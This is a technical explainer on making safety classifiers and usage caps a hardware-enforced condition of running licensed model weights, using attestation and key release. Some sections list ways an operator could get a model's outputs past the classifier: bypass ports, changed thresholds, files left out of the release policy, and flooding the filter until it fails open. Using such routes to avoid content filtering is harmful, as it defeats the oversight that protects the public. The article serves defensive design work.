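# Making safety classifiers and usage limits a condition of running licensed AI model weights

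## What is an attested deployment, and why attach safeguards to licensed weights?

An attested deployment lets the owner of an AI model control which software runs the model on someone else's computer. The owner ships the model encrypted. The computer's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and a key service releases the decryption key only if the owner has approved that software. Vendors sell the technique mainly as protection against theft and snooping, but the owner can also require the software to include content filters, usage caps and checks on who is asking. This makes the safeguards a technical condition of running the model as well as a term of the licence.

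### Weights and the software that runs them

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights are stored in a file that can be terabytes in size and does nothing by itself. A separate program, the serving software, loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, combines them with a user's prompt in a long series of multiplications and additions, and sends back the resulting text. The serving software can also call other programs before and after the model runs.

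Most filters are among those other programs. A safety classifier is usually a smaller model, or a probe inside the main one, that classifies prompts or answers as prohibited or allowed, and the serving software acts on the result. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can load them into different serving software and leave the classifier out. The model's trained refusals are a little harder to remove because they are in the weights themselves, but anyone who can read the weights can also alter them. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse in which guardrails were almost completely absent from "abliterated" models, which are open models that users have altered to stop them refusing.

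Misuse is also cheap for anyone who has the weights. In a report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

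### Three ways to supply a model

A model's owner usually runs it as an online service. The owner can then update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. But every prompt goes to the owner's machines, which some customers cannot accept. When Google announced that its closed Gemini models would run in customers' own data centres, Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that organisations under strict regulatory or sovereignty rules could previously choose only open-source models.

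Publishing the weights openly solves that customer's problem, but the owner loses control of them. Anyone can download the file, change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall it.

The third route is to encrypt the weights so that they open only on an approved machine. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces the idea to MLCapsule, a system published in 2021 that ran a provider's model in an isolated environment on the user's own device. Commercial versions are recent. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises Gemini came with confidential computing on both processors and AI chips, and with built-in tools to detect harmful content. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard for the same purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE says it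 ran the key exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and checks only the protocol's logic.

| | Owner's own service | Openly published weights | Encrypted weights on an approved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machine | The model owner | Anyone | The operator |
| Who can read the weights | The model owner | Anyone | The model owner, and the approved software on the operator's machine |
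| Who can read the prompts | The model owner | Whoever runs the machine | The approved software, and whoever it passes them to |
| Can a user of the machine drop the filter? | No | Yes | Not while the hardware protection holds |
| Can the owner withdraw the model? | Yes | No | The owner can refuse to release the key again |

This effort makes sense only for a model that is better than what people can download. RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it against theft, and the same is true of putting conditions on its use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A user blocked by the filter can wait for an open model of similar ability, so the conditions on any one model probably delay that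 user by months rather than decades.

### Three parties, and what each hides from the others

Suppose an AI company licenses its best model to a national cloud company, which runs data centres for its country's public sector. Ministries use the model to draft and summarise documents, and hospitals use it to work through patient records. National rules require all of this data to stay on the cloud company's machines. In this field, the AI company is called the model owner, the cloud company is called the operator, and the ministries and hospitals are called the data owners.

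The model owner wants nobody else to read the weights or the architecture. The data owners want their prompts and answers hidden from the model owner as much as from the operator. Some vendors already sell this data protection separately. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes a service designed to hide customers' data from both the cloud provider and Cohere, the company that built the model. The operator has less to hide and mostly wants to be able to show the other two that it cannot read the model or the data. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's design for such deployments, the operator also prevents the model owner from administering its platform, and nothing in the design stops the operator from shutting the model down.

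These wishes are compatible, but together they prevent the model owner from seeing how the model is used. The company could notice an account asking about nerve agents every night on its own service, but on the national cloud it sees neither prompts nor answers. It also has no technical means to enforce the contract, as Pogorelec notes of weights that leave their builder's servers. The main argument for tying safeguards to the weights is that only software on the operator's machine, approved in advance by the owner, can check prompts against the acceptable-use policy (the written terms on what the model may be used for) before the model answers.

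### How a machine proves what it is running

Encrypting the file on disk gives the owner only limited protection, because the chips need the unencrypted weights to compute. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. So the weights must be readable somewhere in memory, and on an ordinary computer the administrator can read the memory. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a software-only approach that combines an encrypted file format for weights with a remote service that issues keys under a licence policy. The customer needs only a standard Python environment. This stops someone who merely copies the file, but it offers much less protection against the customer's own administrator, who controls the machine on which the weights are decrypted.

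A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes this gap in hardware. It is a part of a processor, or of a virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from outside access, including by the operating system and the administrator. A confidential virtual machine is a larger TEE that contains a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are two technologies that provide confidential virtual machines.

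Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that in a GPU's confidential mode, hardware firewalls block the host from a region of the GPU's memory, and the TEE on the main processor encrypts weights and prompts before they go to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a throughput loss of only 4–7%. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced general availability of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for parties that do not trust one another.

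The owner cannot learn from secrecy alone what is running behind the shield, so the hardware takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software or configuration, at the moment of loading. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different string. An attestation is a statement of these measurements, signed with a key that the hardware protects. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that in AI governance the word can also cover documents about a model's fairness or approved uses, but here it always means the signed hardware statement. A reference value is a measurement that the owner has approved in advance. In key release, a key service compares the attested measurement with the reference value and, if they match, sends the decryption key to that one machine.

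Suppose the entire approved configuration is a file containing only the word "hello". The common hash function SHA-256 turns it into a string that begins 2cf24dba, which the owner records as the reference value. When the national cloud loads the same file, its hardware reports the same string, and the key service releases the key. If a technician then changes the file to "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3, and the key service withholds the key. It would do the same whether the technician had switched off a classifier or corrected a typing error, because the hash doesn't show what changed or why.

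The technique can cover the model file too. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the hardware measures the serving software, which then hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the result to the attestation. The owner can trust this hash because the hardware has measured the program that computed it. In principle, an owner could treat a classifier's weights the same way.

### What an owner may want to require

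Most lists of safeguards start with classifiers. An input classifier checks the prompt and an output classifier checks the answer. Both are useful because a harmless-looking question can draw out a dangerous reply. On the national cloud, the owner might require classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but these could also block the hospitals' microbiologists, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens.

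Rate limits cap how much a caller can request in a given time. They make large-scale misuse harder, and they also make it harder to collect enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. RAND lists both classifiers and per-account limits among its defences against model extraction through the interface. Its experts disagreed about a related measure, a cap on the total output of any system with access to the weights. Some thought it extremely useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

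The remaining conditions limit who can use the software, where it runs and what it is used for. The owner may want it to serve only accounts belonging to the named ministries and hospitals, and to run only in data centres inside the country. The owner may also want to limit purposes, which are much harder for a program to check than accounts. For example, the licence could permit summarising patient records but forbid screening political opponents.

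These safeguards are not unique to licensed weights. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the safeguards that its members use or study, and says that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build on someone else's model. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. An attestation can show that the required classifier was loaded, but the classifier may still miss some misuse.

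### Protection against theft, and limits on use

Much of the case for confidential computing in AI goes back to RAND's report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. It defines five security levels by the threats a system can probably withstand: amateurs (SL1), most opportunistic professionals (SL2), criminal syndicates and disloyal employees (SL3), most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (SL4), and top-priority operations by the most capable states (SL5). RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND did not specify which level a given model needs, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider SL4 and SL5 appropriate for models with dangerous capabilities.

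RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4. Attackers of that class can be expected to know of many software flaws that nobody else does, so RAND no longer trusts an operating system to guard weights in use and wants the critical protections in hardware. It requires the TEE to resist physical attack, which GPU versions did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated in the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only signed code that has been specified and audited beforehand and that can output nothing about the weights except the model's response.

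RAND limits its scope to the stealing, copying or mimicry of weights, and expressly excludes the misuse of legitimate access. The national cloud operator has a licence, so its access is legitimate. Serving software could answer every question from every caller, including questions about nerve agents, and still meet all of RAND's conditions as long as no weights leaked.

If the TEE will run only the code someone has specified, the model owner can include a classifier in the specification. The same hash comparison that keeps out a weight-stealing program will then keep out a version without the classifier. But adding safeguards somewhat increases the risk of weight theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the TEE to do only what inference strictly requires with weights and prompts, and to contain as little third-party code as possible. Every classifier, request counter and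 identity check adds code to the one place where the weights are readable, and a flaw in that code could expose them.

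## How can the decryption key be withheld until the safeguards are in place?

The key service releases the decryption key for the weights only when the conditions in the model owner's release policy are met. The owner can make a safeguard compulsory by adding its measurement to those conditions. Adding a classifier this way doesn't change the cryptography. How well the requirement is enforced depends mostly on who can edit the policy and whether the policy covers every file that affects the safeguard.

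### From encrypted file to running model

Before sending its model to the national cloud, the AI company encrypts the weights with a random data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common refinement, envelope encryption, in which the key service encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The encrypted data key can then travel with the weights, and the key service handles a few dozen bytes at each launch instead of terabytes. The national cloud can store and copy both files but cannot read them. A thief could still keep copies and wait for someone to break the encryption or the key service, a risk the white paper lists.

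The launch then goes roughly as follows. The steps combine the white paper's design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own machines.

1. The operator starts the owner's image in a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the first software to load, and each stage of the startup measures the next.
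2. The machine asks for the key. The verifier, the program that checks attestations for the key service, replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. Software inside the TEE generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in protected memory.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurements, the nonce and the public key. The GPU signs its own statement about its firmware and its confidential mode.
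5. The verifier checks that genuine chips made the signatures and that the nonce is the one it issued. It then compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If every condition in the release policy holds, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the machine's public key and sends it.
7. The software in the TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting prompts.

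The processor sends Sign(*m*, *n*, *p*), where *m* is the measurements, *n* is the nonce and *p* is the public key. The key service returns the data key, encrypted under *p*, only if the signature is valid, *n* is fresh and *m* satisfies the policy.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the operator could record the attestation from a compliant launch, then start a version with no classifier and send the recording. The public key prevents the operator from running a compliant machine alongside a noncompliant one and passing off the first machine's fresh attestation as the second's. The signature covers the compliant machine's public key, and the data key is encrypted with that public key, so the noncompliant machine cannot decrypt it.

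NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the system must fail closed, withholding the key if the evidence, the reference values or the policy do not match. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the same when the key service is down. An outage at the AI company could therefore leave a hospital without the model after a routine restart. However, a machine that already has the key can keep running. In NVIDIA's tests, decryption fails during startup if the model provider has disabled the key, so disabling it prevents only new launches.

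### Where the key service runs, and who can edit its policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the release policy can technically decrypt the weights by adding a rule that releases the key to their own program. The same person could delete a classifier from the list of conditions. The two companies compare three places for the key service.

The most convenient place to keep the key is the model owner's account at the cloud that hosts the model. Some clouds' key services can already check attestations, so the owner has little to build. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, give themselves access to the key with a simple policy edit and decrypt them. The host also has physical and network access to the key service and could bypass the policy. In the running example this would be a poor choice,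 because the national cloud would be enforcing the owner's conditions on itself.

The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps at a different cloud. The host then has no part in deciding whether to release the key, but a dishonest or hacked employee of the model owner could still edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore seem to overstate the benefit when they write that this setup eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker. The owner also has to secure a connection over an outside network and build a service that protects its keys and validates attestations correctly. A mistake in the validation could let a malicious image pass.

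The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE itself, next to the serving software. The service generates the key there and the key never leaves, as RAND's two highest security levels require. If the policy is part of the measured software, changing it requires launching a different image with a different measurement. This approach is awkward to engineer because some current TEEs have no persistent storage for secrets, so the key may survive only as long as the TEE stays switched on. The owner also loses an easy way to refuse the next launch, unless the software requires the owner's consent each time.

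| Place for the key service | Who could change the release policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's account at the host cloud | The owner's administrators, anyone who hijacks their accounts, and in practice the host | The operator may also be the host |
| Owner's own machine | The owner's administrators, or someone who compromises them | The owner must build and secure the service, and connect it over an outside network |
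| Inside the TEE | Nobody without launching a different image, if the policy is part of the measured software | Storing the key through restarts, and refusing later launches |

The virtual-machine edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes an arrangement outside this list, in which the model provider puts its keys and release policy into a key service on the customer's premises. *Reference Implementations*, also from NVIDIA, describes a version built with the security company Fortanix, in which the model provider controls the policy for the model key and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. An on-site service suits a government that wants no outside connection. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the owner of the weights controls the key service, and only software protects it, the host has the technical means to decrypt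 the weights. The owner would want the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys), and would also need to know that the operator cannot change the module's rules for releasing them.

Control of the reference values matters just as much. NVIDIA assigns them to a separate "key-release authority" in its trust model, but in its step-by-step flow for containers, the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register them. If the national cloud can register a reference value on its own, it can register one for an image without the classifier. That image would then pass every check, and the key service would release the key. The AI company should therefore keep the right to approve reference values, even if others register them.

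Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise owners to log each use of the key service and, for especially risky models, to keep it offline until it is needed for a launch. If the national cloud restarts its machines only a few times a month, an employee of the AI company could review each request before connecting the service.

### What the policy must cover

A genuine classifier can be in place and still provide no protection. Many classifiers give each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the serving software blocks prompts that score above a threshold. If the threshold is set to 1, the classifier still runs on every prompt, but the software blocks none of them. The release policy therefore has to cover the settings and surrounding software as well as the classifier.

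| What the policy covers | What the operator could do if the owner left it out |
|---|---|
| Serving image | Run a version that never calls the classifier |
| Launch settings | Start the approved version with the filter switched off |
| Classifier weights | Substitute a classifier that approves everything |
| Thresholds | Raise the blocking score until nothing reaches it |
| Category lists | Remove biological weapons from the banned subjects |
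| Prompt templates | Rewrite the instructions given to a classifier that is itself a language model |
| Routing rules | Send some accounts' prompts around the classifier |
| Debug state | Read the weights in memory, or change a classifier's result there |
| Firmware | Use a version with a known hole in the memory protection |

Debug state is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA GPUs have three modes: "on", "off" and "devtools". Devtools mode allows debugging and profiling but keeps the other security features, so a policy that checked only whether those features were active might accept it. The white paper adds that if weights can be decrypted in a TEE running in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too.

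The settings can be stored in the serving image or in separate files. If they are in the image, its hash covers them. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* states that a change to the inference server, the drivers or any "policy-relevant configuration" alters the measurements and so affects which keys the service releases. The owner still has to decide which configuration is relevant. If the serving software reads its thresholds after startup from an unmeasured file in ordinary storage, changing that file would not change the attestation.

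If the files are separate, a measured startup program must hash each one and add the result to the attestation before the machine requests the key. This takes more work, but a refusal can then be traced to the file that changed, and the owner can adjust a threshold without rebuilding the image. Separate files also suit the white paper's design, in which the TEE runs a loader that holds none of the owner's secrets and can run many models. An owner who wants to keep the classifier secret could ship it encrypted and have the startup program hash the encrypted file.

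For the national cloud, a short policy might look like this. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

```
Policy 7: national cloud

Release the key "national-cloud-weights" only if every line holds:

  nonce               the one just issued
  processor           genuine AMD SEV-SNP, approved firmware, debugging off
  GPU                 genuine NVIDIA, approved firmware and driver, mode "on"
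  serving image       7c1e
  launch settings     09ab
  classifier weights  a94f
  thresholds          51d0
  category list       c83d
  prompt template     6e05
  routing rules       b712

Otherwise keep the key and log the line that failed.
Only two of the model owner's security staff, acting together,
can change this policy or its reference values.
```

On Monday the national cloud launches the model with the approved files, and the key service releases the key. That afternoon, hospital microbiologists complain that the model refuses ordinary questions about pathogens. A technician raises the blocking score for biological weapons in the threshold file from 0.80 to 0.95 and restarts the machine on Tuesday.

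| | Approved value | Monday's launch | Tuesday's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving image | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Launch settings | 09ab | 09ab | 09ab |
| Classifier weights | a94f | a94f | a94f |
| Thresholds | 51d0 | 51d0 | **e2b7** |
| Category list | c83d | c83d | c83d |
| Prompt template | 6e05 | 6e05 | 6e05 |
| Routing rules | b712 | b712 | b712 |
| Processor and GPU checks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
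| Key service | | Releases the key | Keeps the key and logs "thresholds" |

The serving software starts on Tuesday but cannot answer anything, because it has only encrypted weights. The technician can restore the old file or ask the AI company to accept 0.95. If the company agrees, it hashes the new file and adds the hash to the policy. The hospitals may have a good reason for the higher threshold, but the company's staff have to judge that because the key service cannot. The machine stays down until they do, unless the technician restores the old file.

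NVIDIA's acceptance tests follow the same pattern. The system must release a harmless test key to an approved machine and refuse it to any machine with an altered image, altered launch parameters or a GPU in the wrong mode. Each refusal should include a reason and the policy version. The audit log must leave out prompts and answers, so that the owner can see that a launch failed without learning anything about the patients.

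### Exact hashes or a trusted signature

The example policy lists exact hashes. The owner could instead configure the key service to accept any file signed with a private key that the owner keeps. Anyone with the matching public key can check such a signature.

Signatures are more convenient because an owner who fixes a classifier can sign and ship the new version, and the key service will accept it without a policy change. One signature can also cover several files. The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) signs a list of files and their hashes, and the list can include weights, configuration files and datasets. An owner could sign a classifier, its thresholds and its category list as one bundle, which would stop an operator from combining a new classifier with old thresholds.

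But a signature shows who approved a file, not whether they would approve it today. If the owner's engineers once signed a test build with the classifier disabled, the operator can launch that build for as long as the policy accepts the signing key. The operator can also launch old versions with known flaws, unless the owner has a way to retire them. Anyone who steals the signing key can approve any file. With exact hashes, the key service accepts only what is on the list, but every change needs a new approval.

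NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has both a signature and a hash for the workload image, and it requires someone to register the guest image's hash before the key service releases any production key. Cohere, whose Model Vault hides customers' prompts from Cohere itself, signs the policy instead. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the policy contains the expected measurements for a given software version, and that Cohere publishes each policy as a signed release. On AMD machines, the customer's software installs a policy only after checking its signature, which ties the policy to an entry in a public log. Signing the policy probably suits safeguards best, because the policy still pins the exact classifier and thresholds, while the signature and the log show where each version came from.

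### How several parties can agree on one image

The ministries and the national cloud, like the AI company, need to trust the image. The ministries want to know that it does not secretly send their prompts back to the AI company. They have reason to check, because NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a malicious workload image from the model provider. The national cloud has the same concern because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

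Reading the source code helps only if the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the model owner builds the image, the other parties cannot rule out that it added a function that reveals their data. The owner has the same problem if the operator builds the image, because the operator could add a function that leaks the weights. A hacker with access to the build system could add either function.

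A reproducible build always produces the same image from the same source and agreed tools. The AI company, the national cloud and an auditor for the ministries each build the image separately and compare hashes. If the hashes match, they all have the same image, and the national cloud can run any of the copies. The AI company puts that hash in its release policy. The ministries check for the same hash before they send any prompts.

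Compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE must all be reproducible, because a timestamp in one file is enough to change the hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel, a build tool that can produce reproducible images for Google's Confidential Space. If a reproducible build isn't possible, they suggest using binary-analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or taking a ready-made image from a third party that has published such assurances. By default, NVIDIA expects the parties only to agree on signed and measured builds, without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It treats source review and reproducible builds as extras for high-assurance deployments.

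Anyone who can study a classifier and its thresholds can search offline for prompts that get past it, so the AI company will probably want to keep the classifier and threshold files encrypted and publish only their hashes. The ministries could then confirm that the code passes each prompt to a classifier and sends it nowhere else, but they could not see what the classifier blocks. A ministry worried that a foreign company was filtering political topics would have to test the classifier with sample prompts or get an auditor access to the files.

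### What the published designs require

None of the designs from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, NVIDIA, Red Hat or Cohere makes a safety classifier a condition of releasing the key, though most of them could.

The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is about confidentiality. It requires that the workload be authorised and leak neither weights nor data. It does not list classifiers among the things to check, although Anthropic uses them on its own service.

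NVIDIA published its architecture in two editions, one for whole virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers (packaged programs) across many machines. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for Kubernetes gives May 2026 as the first general release. The virtual-machine edition lists the image's contents as the inference server, an attestation client, startup logic, GPU libraries, certificate setup, health checks and "nothing else". Read literally, that list excludes a separate classifier. But NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read prompts or answers to run inside the attested boundary. Because a classifier has to read them, an owner who added one under NVIDIA's rules would have to put it where the hardware measures it.

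Red Hat takes a similar approach with open-source parts. According to Red Hat (2026), its confidential containers each run in their own virtual machine, and a project called Trustee checks the evidence against the policies before supplying decryption keys. In an earlier exploration with the open-source project Tinfoil, Red Hat packed the encrypted weights into a container image. The model provider verifies the machine before releasing the key, and the user verifies it before sending data. Red Hat presented that work as research rather than a supported product, and NVIDIA lists Red Hat's support for confidential GPUs as a technology preview. The policy could include a classifier's measurement, but Red Hat mentions only approved hardware and software as conditions.

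Cohere's design protects customers' prompts rather than the model weights. Cohere's *Supported Models* describes encrypted vaults on infrastructure that Cohere manages, so Cohere has no outside operator from whom to withhold the weights. The customer's software sends a nonce or checks a short-lived token, compares the measured firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy with the approved values, and refuses to send the prompt if they differ. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* covers keys for memory and for customers' requests, but none for weights. Each answer also comes with an attestation certificate, so the customer can check which software produced it. This feature would be useful for safeguards, because key release gives the owner a check only at launch.

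*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the closest published design to a safeguard condition, though it comes from outside the field of weight protection. All of an AI agent's inputs and outputs pass through a wrapper program that contains a public guardrail and its configuration. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent as a secret input only after the TEE has measured the wrapper. For each prompt *x* and response *r*, the hardware signs an attestation that contains the wrapper's measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), so the user can confirm that the response came through the known guardrail.

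This loading order already suits licensed weights because the guardrail is measured before the secret arrives. But the developer supplies the agent voluntarily and wants to convince users that the guardrail is there. A model owner would itself check the measurement and withhold the weights' decryption key if the guardrail was missing.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's open standard, as keeping the release conditions alongside the model so that only an approved serving application can use the weights. An owner could approve only applications that include its classifier, and the same approach would work in NVIDIA's or Red Hat's designs.

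Large commercial clouds do not yet make this easy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for running models, found that Google and Amazon both sell confidential computing but do not offer it through their main model-serving interfaces, Vertex AI and Bedrock. For now, an owner who wants to withhold the key until the safeguards are in place would have to combine the parts above and write its own acceptance tests. NVIDIA's tests already include launches with a modified image and with a GPU in the wrong mode. The owner would add a launch with the approved image but a changed threshold file, and check that the key service refuses to release the key.

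## How must a classifier be built into the serving software so that every answer passes through it?

The serving software must offer no way to reach the model, or to get an answer out of it, except through the classifier. A matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded the approved software, including the classifier. The hash will still match if that software contains a route around the classifier.

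### How traffic can miss a working classifier

Suppose the image for the national cloud listens on two network ports. Ministries send messages to one port, and the software passes each one to the classifier. An engineer at the AI company added the other port to measure the model's speed, and it sends messages straight to the model. The key service releases the key because the AI company approved the image with both ports in it. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity" (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*), so it doesn't show that every port leads to the classifier. A technician at the national cloud who finds the speed-test port can send the model any message without the classifier checking it.

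Commercial filters have documented gaps. Microsoft's content filter checks both prompts and answers but does not cover audio models such as Whisper. LiteLLM, a gateway program for language models, has a logging mode that scans the text of requests and responses but skips tool-call arguments and attached documents.

The owner wants every prompt and answer to pass through the classifier, a property security engineers call complete mediation. To test a design for it, the owner can draw every connection in the serving software as an arrow and then delete the classifier from the drawing. If a prompt can still get from a caller to the model, or an answer from the model to a caller, the design has a bypass. The drawing must include batch jobs, file uploads, saved answers and error logs. If an error log containing the model's answers leaves the TEE, the operator can read the answers the classifier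 blocked.

The owner has to inspect the source code and try each route before approving the image. Attestation then keeps the result valid, because adding a route would change the measurement.

### Four places for the classifier

In the simplest arrangement, the program that runs the model also runs the classifier, calling it as a function before the model starts and again while it generates the answer. The owner has one software image to measure and one program to search for bypasses. However, the classifier shares memory with the readable weights, so a flaw in the classifier's code could expose them.

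Running the classifier in a separate container inside the same TEE keeps it apart from the model, and the owner's software can restart a crashed classifier without reloading terabytes of weights. But the containers communicate over an internal network, so the model's container must accept connections only from the classifier's. The attestation must therefore cover both container images, the network rules and the list of containers that may run. Otherwise the operator could add its own container and connect it to the model.

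The classifier can also run in a separate TEE, perhaps on another machine, where several copies of the model can share it. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a similar chain in a commercial service. An attested router decrypts each request, checks the attestation of the machine that runs the requested model, and forwards the request over an encrypted channel only if the check passes. A model owner would also need the model's TEE to check the classifier's attestation before accepting a connection. Otherwise, the operator could skip the classifier and connect to the model directly.

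Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a relay that carries requests from AI agents to commercial model providers. Its measured image includes the permitted destinations. The host can make a request fail but cannot redirect it or alter the answer. Only 851 lines of code handle readable text, and the relay adds about six milliseconds per request. AEGIS does no filtering, though, and adding a classifier would require far more code.

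An outside gateway is an ordinary program between the callers and the model. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one such service that screens prompts and responses for applications on Google's cloud or others. The model's TEE could require every prompt to carry the gateway's signature and could encrypt every answer so that only the gateway can read it. But if the national cloud runs the gateway, it holds the gateway's keys and can sign any prompt or decrypt any answer. If the AI company runs the gateway, it can read the prompts that the ministries want to hide from it.

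| Place for the classifier | What the owner must have attested | What happens if the classifier crashes or times out |
|---|---|---|
| Same process as the model | The serving image, with the classifier's files and settings | A crash usually stops the model too. After a timeout, the error-handling code decides |
| Separate container, same TEE | Both images, the network rules and the list of permitted containers | No prompt reaches the model, if the classifier is the only route |
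| Another attested TEE | Both machines, each of which checks the other | The same, and a network fault between the machines also stops service |
| Outside gateway | The model's TEE, including its demand for the gateway's signature. The gateway itself stays unproven | The TEE refuses unsigned prompts. Without that demand, callers can go around the gateway |

For the national cloud, a separate container in the same TEE is probably the best default, because it keeps the classifier's code away from the weights and adds no outside connection that the operator could cut.

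### What happens when the classifier fails

If a classifier does not reply, the serving software can either let the prompt through (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a blog post, argues that teams often make this choice by accident. For example, error-handling code that logs the problem and carries on will fail open.

Some vendors let customers choose whether to block or allow requests when a filter fails. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* rejects requests that Model Armor fails to process by default, but a customer can choose to let them proceed. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, has a setting called "Enforce But Ignore On Error" that blocks violations but lets traffic through when the filter has an outage. TrueFoundry suggests it as a middle step before strict enforcement, so that an outage does not take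 down the customer's application.

That is reasonable for a company protecting its own chatbot, because it has no motive to break its own filter, but an operator who wants an unfiltered answer does. According to the blog post, teams usually give the classifier less computing capacity than the main model, so it is the first part to fall behind under load. Suppose the national cloud's classifier can check five prompts a second and eight arrive. The queue grows by three a second, so after about 17 seconds a new prompt has to wait ten seconds. If the software times out after ten seconds and fails open, prompts start to reach the model unchecked. A caller could cause this by sending a flood of harmless messages. The operator could cause it more easily, because a TEE hides memory from the host but still depends on the host for processor time and network access.

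A required classifier has to fail closed, meaning that the system returns no answers when the classifier isn't working, and this behavior has to be built into the measured software. A hospital therefore loses the model whenever the classifier breaks. Spare classifier capacity and automatic restarts reduce these outages. The owner's acceptance tests should include stopping the classifier while the model is running and sending a harmless prompt along every route. Each prompt should return an error.

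### Why encrypted prompts force the filter into the TEE

The ministries encrypt their prompts so that only attested software can read them. A filter running anywhere else would receive only encrypted text, which it can't classify. The filter must therefore run inside a TEE, either the one running the model or another that the ministries have agreed to trust.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, offers a partial alternative. In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both a model and its guardrail on encrypted prompts. Their server calculates *Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R*, where *Y* is the model's answer, *R* is a standard refusal and *g* is the guardrail's output, 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. The user decrypts *Z* and gets either the answer or the refusal, while the prompt and the guardrail's output stay encrypted on the server. Because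 the encrypted arithmetic is approximate, *g* may come out as 0.01 instead of 0, which would leave a trace of the blocked answer in *Z*. The server adds random noise to hide this trace.

The encrypted guardrails made the same decision as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases. But with encryption, Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta with eight billion weights, needed about 140 GiB of extra GPU memory when it ran separately, compared with roughly 16 GB without encryption. The method also protects the wrong party for this purpose, because the server has full access to the model and an operator running it could copy the weights.

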